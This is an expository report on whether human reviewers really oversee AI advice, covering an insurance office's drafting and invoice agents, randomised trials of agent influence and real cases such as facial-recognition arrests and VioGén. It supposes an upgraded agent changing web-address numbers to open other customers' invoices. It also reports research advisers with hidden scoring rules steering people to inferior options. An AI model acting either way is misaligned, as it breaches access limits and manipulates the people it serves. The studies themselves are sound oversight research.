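With the old model, 60 of every 1,000 draft letters were wrong. Of these, 45 had obvious mistakes, such as another customer's name, and the handlers caught them all. The other 15 each contained a plausible misreading of an exclusion, and the handlers caught three. They caught 48 of the 60 wrong letters, or 80%, and the other 12 went out.

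The new model makes only 20 errors per 1,000 letters, but 15 of them are plausible. If the handlers read as carefully as before, they catch the five glaring errors and three of the plausible ones. Their catch rate falls to 40%, but 12 wrong letters go out, the same number as before, so policyholders are no worse off.

After weeks of nearly perfect drafts, the handlers might start skimming and catch only the five glaring errors. Then 15 wrong letters would go out, three more than before, even though the new model makes a third as many mistakes. In general, an upgrade makes things worse when *e*₂(1 − *c*₂) is greater than *e*₁(1 − *c*₁), where *e* is the error share, *c* is the catch rate, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the old and new models. At best, the vendor can estimate *e*₂. Only the office can measure *c*₂, and only after its handlers have worked with the new model for a while.

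The upgrade also affects the agent that collects missing invoices. When the old model reached a login page on a plumber's website, it reported that the invoice was unavailable. The new one might find that changing a number in the web address opens other customers' invoices, and keep trying numbers until it reaches the right invoice. The handler would see a genuine invoice in the claim file and approve a correct payment. The flow map would look normal, even though the office's agent had gone through other customers' invoices.

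This upgrade should trigger a review even though no use has changed. Liu and colleagues also advise reassessing an agent when its capabilities, tools or setting change. The office can run the new model on old claims with known answers, and test the agent on a copy of a supplier's website with a deliberate flaw. It can then keep the letters in the drafted-then-reviewed tier while restricting the agent to a list of approved sites.

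For most minor updates, a short test on the same past claims after each update is enough. The office should do a full review if the results shift, the agent gets new tools or the vendor reports a higher capability tier. Requiring a full review of every minor update would be excessive, and some offices would respond by not reviewing any. The office should also have the right to keep the old version running while it checks the new one, and it needs to negotiate that right before the vendor announces the upgrade.

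## Testing whether advice is settling the decision

Suppose the one-page summary recommends refusing the flooded-kitchen claim, and the claims handler refuses it. The handler may have read the policy and come to the same view, or may have read only the recommendation. The claim record is the same in both cases and, as with the 95% refusal rate discussed earlier, a high rate of agreement is consistent with either.

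A better question is whether the handler would have paid if the summary had recommended payment. The advice effect measures this as the chance of choosing an option when the AI favours it, minus the chance of choosing the same option when the AI favours the alternative. If handlers refuse 70% of borderline claims when the summary favours refusal and 60% when it favours payment, the advice effect is 10 points and they are mostly deciding for themselves. If the figures are 90% and 20%, the effect is 70 points and their decisions depend heavily on the summary.

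Once a handler has judged a claim, that judgment will influence any second one. Measuring the effect of the advice therefore requires randomly assigning handlers to two groups that get opposite advice on the same claim.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The most direct measurement of whether an AI agent's advice is settling the decision is in *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic released in October 2026. The researchers wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains.

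Fifty analysts, all practised in causal inference (working out from data what caused what), spent about an hour on a task with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative had subsidised an advisory service, and about 40% of its members had joined. The board would keep the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to estimate the benefit and make a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

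| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

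A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip that the analyst didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden instruction told the agent to argue honestly for the chosen option, never to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

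On the first four decisions, they chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%.

If analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, they went against it 14% of the time. When the two options are equally popular, an analyst therefore picks yield per hectare 86% of the time if the agent favours it and 14% of the time if the agent favours the other measure. The advice effect is the difference, 72 points.

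The result doesn't depend on the two options being equally popular. Let *a* be the chance that analysts choose an option when the agent favours it, and *b* the chance that they choose it when the agent favours the alternative. If a fair coin decides which option the agent favours, the rate of agreement is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, so *a* − *b* = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. For example, the difference would be 0.72 if analysts chose an option 96% of the time with the agent's support and 24% of the time without it.

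The 72 points are also a share of decisions, if nobody chose an option just to defy the agent. In that case, the coin flip settled 72% of the choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured. In half of that 28%, the coin happened to pick the option the analyst would have chosen anyway, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement.

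When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues put this at 53 percentage points above the rate when the agent agreed, so only about 7% switched when it agreed. The agent was therefore changing analysts' opinions as well as supplying opinions to those who had none.

### The smaller effect on the recommendation

The advice effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. By the usual approximation, the true effect could be anywhere from about −1 to 35 points. The researchers also checked whether the agent led analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and even less certain (p = 0.110).

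The technical details on which the analysts gave way largely determined the decision. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, notes that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. If the gain were 5% when measured by yield per hectare but 2% when measured by yield per unit of cost, accepting the agent's choice of measure would largely settle what the analyst recommended.

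The four earlier coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the 72-point result. Still, someone who tested only the last step would have concluded that the adviser had little influence. The choice of measure needs its own entry on a flow map.

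### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected a coin flip.

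Wright and others took this to mean that the agent had influenced people without their knowledge. That may be true of many of them, but the figures don't prove it. Someone who hears a good argument and accepts it can fairly repeat it, and "the agent suggested it" isn't a justification for a statistical method. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. It is safer to conclude that an organisation that asks staff to explain their decisions will get sensible explanations, which will rarely reveal how much the AI contributed.

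### How far the trial can be trusted

The participants were few but reasonably qualified. According to 新智元, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and none had a background in farming. Someone who had run a cooperative might have had firm views on whether large farms should count for more. The data were also synthetic.

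The researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they tested the company's own product. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers who can see early results may choose the analysis that suits them, even unintentionally. That could matter for a borderline result such as the 17 points, but it could hardly account for the 72 points.

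A more serious limit is the lack of correct answers, which means the trial can't show that following the agent made anyone's work worse. An analyst who thinks two options are about equally good loses little by taking the one the agent suggests. The effect would probably be smaller for a claim that the policy wording clearly settles.

The hidden instruction is less of a limitation than it seems. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs without one. An ordinary agent also favors some options over others, and if fifty teams follow the same preferences, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

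### Advisers with a hidden aim, and advisers that are wrong

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2026. In it, 233 people rated their options in hypothetical financial or emotional situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each situation had one option that suited the person best and three inferior ones. Participants then talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

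One adviser was neutral. Another had a secret scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that a person would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones.

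These figures aren't directly comparable with the 72 points, because participants were stating preferences among four options and didn't have to act on them. The result still rules out one reassuring explanation of the analyst trial, that people follow an adviser only when doing so doesn't harm them. The influence tactics didn't reliably add to the effect, so ordinary one-sided advice was enough to produce it. In the financial situations, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A satisfaction survey would therefore have found little wrong with any of the three, although some participants noticed possible ulterior motives without prompting.

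Advice can do harm without a hidden aim. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got the ordinary recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the whole gap arose on the three faulty cases, the second group scored about 23 points lower on those. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so a training course is weak evidence that staff will weigh its advice properly. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from a real patient, and that information might make a wrong diagnosis easier to spot.

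### Whether expertise protects people

In the analyst trial, none of research experience, self-rated skill or distrust of AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how experts work more closely, through observations of 20 professionals at a large technology company who thought aloud while using an AI agent.

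The participants had 30 minutes for a task that a software company had used in hiring data scientists. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that, as the written brief noted, didn't record who had left. They therefore needed a stand-in for leaving. Left to itself, the agent built one from the same columns it then used for prediction. The resulting model was more than 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless because the model was only reproducing the agent's own definition of leaving.

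Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke the task into parts, looked at the data themselves and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the whole brief and accepted the result. The four participants who both steered the method and criticised the output were all experts. Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, and novices averaged 22%.

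The protection was inconsistent, though. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and one of them had handed the job to three more agents and run out of time before reading the result. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices) didn't notice that it contained the circular error. Expertise seems to have helped people stay involved more than it helped them find this mistake.

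Participants also judged their own involvement poorly. Before the session, they rated on a five-level scale how far they usually stay in charge, and the researchers then rated what they did. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their output afterward, but it was no better than anyone else's. These findings suggest that a job title is a poor substitute for watching someone work, but they come from 20 people at one company, with expertise measured by questionnaire, and Ma and colleagues offer them as a source of hypotheses.

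### How advice gains weight

Someone sitting beside the claims handler should look at the order of events, among other things, because the first figure or opinion that people meet tends to anchor their later judgments, as Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The professionals anchored on the prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted it, while the professionals mostly insisted they had relied on the property's features. In the analyst trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. At the insurance office, the observer would see the handler open the summary before the file and write nothing down in between.

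An adviser also selects which options and evidence the decision-maker sees. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on 17 interviews, several scientists had a similar worry about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. In a claim file, the sign of this is a decision note that never mentions anything the summary left out. If the surveyor recorded an old leak on page 31 and the summary omits it, the observer can wait to see whether the handler mentions it.

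The next check is on the handler's reasons. If the handler's notes repeat phrases from the summary, the handler may have adopted the model's argument, or may have agreed independently and copied the wording to save time. Asking what would have changed the decision is more informative, because a handler who has weighed the evidence can usually name something, such as a plumber's report with an earlier date. Among the participants Ma and colleagues could score on the question, four of seven experts and one of ten novices could explain which features their model used.

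Advice also saves effort, but checking it can take as much effort as it saves. One participant in the think-aloud study said that when the agent produced a lot of code at once, it became difficult to understand, let alone fix. The participants who understood their work best had finished 30% of it on average, while the rest had finished 76%. If people relied on advice without checking it, an observer would see decision times fall and files go unopened. Neither proves there is a problem, since a good summary should save time, but a two-minute decision on a forty-page file does show that the handler didn't read it all.

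Disagreeing with a recommendation becomes harder partly because checking it takes time. Suppose the office's software accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written paragraph to reject it. A handler with thirty claims waiting will reject a recommendation only when nearly certain that it is wrong. If it later proves right, the handler also has to answer for the rejection alone. The observer would hear handlers voice doubts over coffee about claims they had approved on screen, and would find that most rejections came from a few senior people. Neither the analyst trial nor the think-aloud study varied how hard it was to disagree, so the evidence for this is weaker than for the effects of timing. A designer in the think-aloud study did describe a related difficulty. She felt uncomfortable asking the AI to do something she didn't understand, but said she needed to because she had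 no argument of her own to offer instead.

### When following advice is reasonable

A high advice effect can mean that people are sensibly following good advice. In the analyst trial, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90, according to IT之家. The comparison wasn't randomised, because the second group was 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, and they may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large, and it would be odd to tell analysts to ignore a tool that probably prevents so many mistakes.

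For questions with a right answer, the argument for deferring to the model is arithmetic. Suppose a handler judges correctly whether the policy covers a claim 80% of the time, the model does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 claims they will disagree on 23, and the model will be right in 19 of these and the handler in four. A handler who always defers gets 95 claims right instead of 80. Overruling the model helps only if the handler can tell which disagreements are the four where the model is wrong, perhaps by knowing something that isn't in the file.

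This argument doesn't work when the options reflect different priorities. Whether to weight farms equally or by production depends partly on whose gains matter to the cooperative. That is for the board to decide, so it isn't something the model can get right 95% of the time. An analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion hasn't made an error that a reviewer could find, but the board would still be acting on a priority that none of its members had chosen.

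Deferring to the model changes the tier even when it is reasonable, because nobody is weighing the output any more. If the handler always accepts the recommendation, the model's errors on 5% of claims all reach policyholders. In the earlier example, where the handler followed half of the model's misreadings, the expected harm was £30 a claim. Suppose a better model misreads 1% of files instead of 2%, and the handler sensibly stops checking. At £3,000 for each wrongful refusal, the expected harm is still £30, so the office has saved the handler's time but the better model has not reduced the harm.

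If the office accepts that trade-off, it has to stop counting the handler as a safeguard and put the recommendation under the controls for automatic output. If handlers still check each recommendation against the file before accepting it, the drafted-then-reviewed tier fits better. An advice effect above 50 points is a sensible trigger for choosing between the two, because at that level reversing the advice reverses the decision in more than half of cases, assuming again that nobody defies the model on principle.

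The office can measure the effect on its own handlers without putting policyholders at risk by using old claims on which two experienced handlers disagreed. It prepares two honest summaries of each claim, one leaning towards payment and one towards refusal. Each handler sees one version, chosen at random, and decides. The handlers should work at their normal pace with their normal caseload, because people who know they are being tested may read more than usual. With 50 decisions on each version, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is about 10. Fifty decisions on each version are enough to distinguish an effect of 10 points from one of 70.

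## How advice became decisions in agencies, insurers and police forces

The coin flip in the analyst trial made it possible to measure how much the agent's advice determined each choice. Police forces and insurers don't randomise what their software recommends, so their records usually show only how often staff followed the recommendations and what happened next. These records are still valuable because people's liberty, safety and medical care depended on the decisions. Most of the tools are much simpler than a language model, and none is an agent.

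### Face matches that became arrests

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police policies often allow officers to use the results only as leads. The St. Louis policy calls the results "nonscientific" and says they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) compares such policies with what officers did. Its reporters identified 75 US departments that used the software. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

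The figure of 15 counts departments rather than arrests, so a force that broke its rule once counts the same as one that broke it every time. Some of the people arrested may also have been guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft.

The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how a facial recognition match can seem better supported than it is. Detectives near St. Louis had a blurry image of a man who had beaten a security guard. A hood and surgical mask partly hid the attacker's face. The software returned several names, and a detective pursued Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Officers then showed six photographs to the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking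 cap. That identification was the only evidence in the complaint against Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge excluded the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

Even a properly run line-up would have added little. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may pick someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart. The St. Louis database holds more than 250,000 mug shots. If one person in 10,000 looked enough like the attacker to fool a witness, the database would contain about 25 such people, whether or not the attacker was among them. A witness who picks one of them is mostly confirming a resemblance the software had already found.

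In another of the Post's cases, police wrongly arrested Jason Vernau after software correctly identified him in a Miami bank's video. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the arrest. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000.

In January 2025, the Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number in recent years at over a dozen. The Florida man is Robert Dillon, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit accuses police of letting AI "stand in for an investigation". A Tennessee grandmother named Lipps spent six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective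 for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

The most important recent ruling also concerns Florence, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. His complaint says department policy treats a face match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court hasn't yet decided what he did.

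The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that no one would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is a second reviewer, but can't question a match that the application leaves out. Mitha Nandagopalan of the Innocence Project, a criminal justice nonprofit, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who don't disclose the software are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". In Gatlin's case, the complaint said only that he "has been identified". Such omissions make it impossible to know the total number of wrongful arrests. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found hundreds of arrests that followed a match, and many of the people arrested never learned about it.

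### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports abuse will be attacked again. An officer answers a list of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and the software returns a risk level.

The officer then chooses from the protection measures for that level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes measures ranging from occasional discreet checks at the lowest level to an alarm button or a guard at the woman's house at the highest. The officer also sends the score to the prosecutors and judges who will handle her case, so one output influences several decisions.

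The Viogén risk score is officially a recommendation, and officers learn to overrule it when the evidence warrants. They accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report published in The Star. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas reverse-engineered the system from outside after the ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit.

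About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after being assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The score seems to contain real information about risk but also to miss many women in great danger. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were classified as facing little risk. If that share had been constant and the ratings had been unrelated to homicide, about 83 of the 98 women killed would have had low ratings. The actual number was 55, which would make a woman with a higher rating roughly four times as likely to be killed as one with a low rating. This estimate is crude because the killings span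 many years and police gave the higher-rated women more protection, which probably prevented some deaths.

Officers may keep most scores simply because they agree with them, which could also explain the insurance handlers' 95% refusal rate. Professor López-Ossorio told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgments. The share of scores officers keep also doesn't show whether they changed the right women's scores.

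### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The software combined demographic data with answers from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. According to GISWatch, an annual review of technology and human rights, each entry was worth between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

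Clerks could change the result, but the interview gave them little basis for doing so. HIIG explains that the interview questions sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. If a man said he could work mornings but had to look after his father from noon, the clerk would have had to choose the nearest option on the list, and the software would have scored that option. A clerk who left the man's profile unchanged may have agreed with it, or may have had no recognised way to record why it was wrong.

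Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that profiling excluded many unemployed people from support and deprived them of a right of appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and called for such a right. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal for allowing personal data to be used without proper guarantees (*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*). Job centres stopped using the system in 2019, and GISWatch describes the outcome as a successful human rights intervention.

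### A forecast with a staff target

The US insurer UnitedHealth has used a program called nH Predict to forecast how many days of rehabilitation patients will need after leaving hospital. The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans.

UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't decide coverage. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, calls it a "guide" for telling providers and families what care a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

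According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. If the goal applied to each stay, a patient with a 20-day forecast could stay only about five hours longer. If it applied to an employee's average, ten such patients could have two extra days between them, so an employee who gave one patient another week would have to shorten other patients' stays or miss the goal. Either way, an employee who met the goal had little room to depart from the forecast, which was therefore no longer a guide in any ordinary sense.

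Whether staff denied care to meet the goal is still in dispute. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care that the patients' plans covered. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether the program was designed to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

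The case was still far from a verdict that summer. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether the suit can cover a whole class of patients. In their August *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argued that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages based on prices that a regulator has approved. The records UnitedHealth must produce could settle more than the public evidence does. The most useful would be individual files showing what happened when an employee thought a patient needed longer than the forecast.

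### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

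The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong values into the score, often zeros where the records contained something else. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to compare the score staff saw with the correct one, a comparison researchers could not ethically have created by planting errors in real child-abuse cases.

Staff screened in only 66% of the cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those where the correct score would not have triggered the label. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those where a fault had made the score too low, and around 30% of the rest. Later visits supported these choices, as social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others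 in that range.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable difference. The 57% also means that staff investigated most of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, although some of those may have deserved investigation for other reasons. Even the correct score is only the model's estimate, and the study has no independent measure of which children were in danger.

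The tool changed what staff did. Before its launch, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But among such cases after the launch, the rate was about the same whether the displayed score was high or, because of a fault, far too low. If the displayed score had caused the whole increase, the cases with low scores should not have shown it. Perhaps the launch made staff read the records more carefully, or perhaps the fault mainly affected families whose problems were obvious from the call. The fault didn't affect cases at random, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

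### Judges who ignored the recommendation

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent offenders, aiming to keep the least risky quarter out of jail or prison. A defendant who scored below a cut-off had a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked on the front page of the sentencing worksheet. Judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the defendants with a ticked box received an alternative sentence.

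Comparing defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it comes close to measuring the effect of the advice, because the two groups are nearly identical except for the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The 6-point difference isn't directly comparable with the analysts' 72 points, which came from a very different task, but the score clearly didn't decide most of these sentences. Its influence also appeared to decline over time.

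"Judges" is shorthand here. Most sentences in Virginia come from plea deals, and prosecutors see the score while they negotiate.

Judges had aims that the score didn't include. Young defendants score as riskier because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and these judges still did. In simulations, following the score strictly would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants; the actual rise was 4 points. But departing from the score wasn't always fairer. In the courts that seemed to respond to the score most, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

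The Allegheny staff often departed from scores that were wrong, whereas disagreement about the purpose of sentencing often led the Virginia judges to depart from scores that may have been right. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, so it is hard to argue that the judges did much harm by ignoring them.

### What made people defer or depart

These cases differ in country, decade and task, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't prove them. The type of task doesn't explain the pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied over-reliance in diagnosis, where there is a right answer, and distrust of algorithms in forecasts of human behaviour. But VioGén also forecasts human behaviour, and Spanish officers leave nearly every score unchanged.

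Whether staff were already using other information is a better explanation. The Allegheny workers listened to the call and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also done the job for years without a score. In Poland the clerk's main source was an interview that the software had already reduced to points. Access to other information isn't enough on its own, though. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after a face match even though they had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that pointed to someone else.

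Whether staff reject an output probably also depends on what they would have left without it. A hotline worker who ignores the score still has the call, and a Virginia judge still has the ordinary sentencing guidelines, but a detective who rejects the only match has no suspect. None of the studies measured this pressure, but the St. Louis detectives turned to the software after months of failed searching.

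Requiring an extra step to override a tool doesn't seem to guarantee deference. Allegheny's staff declined to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though they had to involve a supervisor each time. In Virginia, judges could ignore the tick and impose the usual jail term without explanation. They had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only added an alternative to the permitted range.

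Fear of blame can make decisions harsher or more lenient. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would have been harmless. The state also introduced a score for sex offenders, meant to allow longer sentences for the riskiest, but sentences for rape fell overall. One of the researchers' explanations is that a low score acted as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. Fear of blame would also discourage a Spanish officer from lowering a woman's risk level, but it gives the officer no reason to keep a low one. It therefore can't fully explain the 95%, although raising a level also uses patrols that other women may need.

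Targets are different because they can change a decision without changing what the employee believes. A UnitedHealth employee could be certain that a patient needed another week and still have a reason to end the stay. If STAT's account is right, training that employee to question the forecast would have achieved little while the target remained.

The evidence on time per case is the weakest. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that time to inspect the records helped the Allegheny workers, and they cite earlier research linking time pressure to over-reliance. But none of the accounts in this section compares quick decisions with similar slow ones, and police did not arrest Gatlin until eight months after the attack.

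The wording of a rule may also matter. The St. Louis policy told officers what a match couldn't justify, which left them to judge whether they had enough other evidence. Detroit agreed to a more demanding rule in 2024, when it paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Its officers must now collect independent evidence before applying for an arrest warrant, so a supervisor can ask to see it.

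## Testing whether human review catches errors

People who sign off on finished AI drafts rarely work under a rule as strict as Detroit's. You can't tell from the signature on a refusal letter whether the handler opened the claim file.

The office can test how reliable that signature is by mixing known mistakes, called seeded errors, into real outputs and counting how many the handlers stop. Researchers have tried this on doctors who send AI-written messages and on software testers who approve an agent's commands. Both groups missed most of the errors.

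### Doctors answering patients from AI drafts

Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited and sent 18 AI-written replies to fictional patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that needs urgent treatment.

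The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 caught all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in it. Of the doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

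A simulation with twenty doctors and four errors is too small to give a precise catch rate, and a doctor who knows the patient might notice more. Clinicians also seem more selective at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots they used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used before sending. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less watchful, and a more reliable tool would give them even less reason to check.

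Human review works much better on some drafts than on others. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a misheard word often looks odd, and someone who was in the room knows what was said. But a doctor checking a drafted reply first has to work out the right reply.

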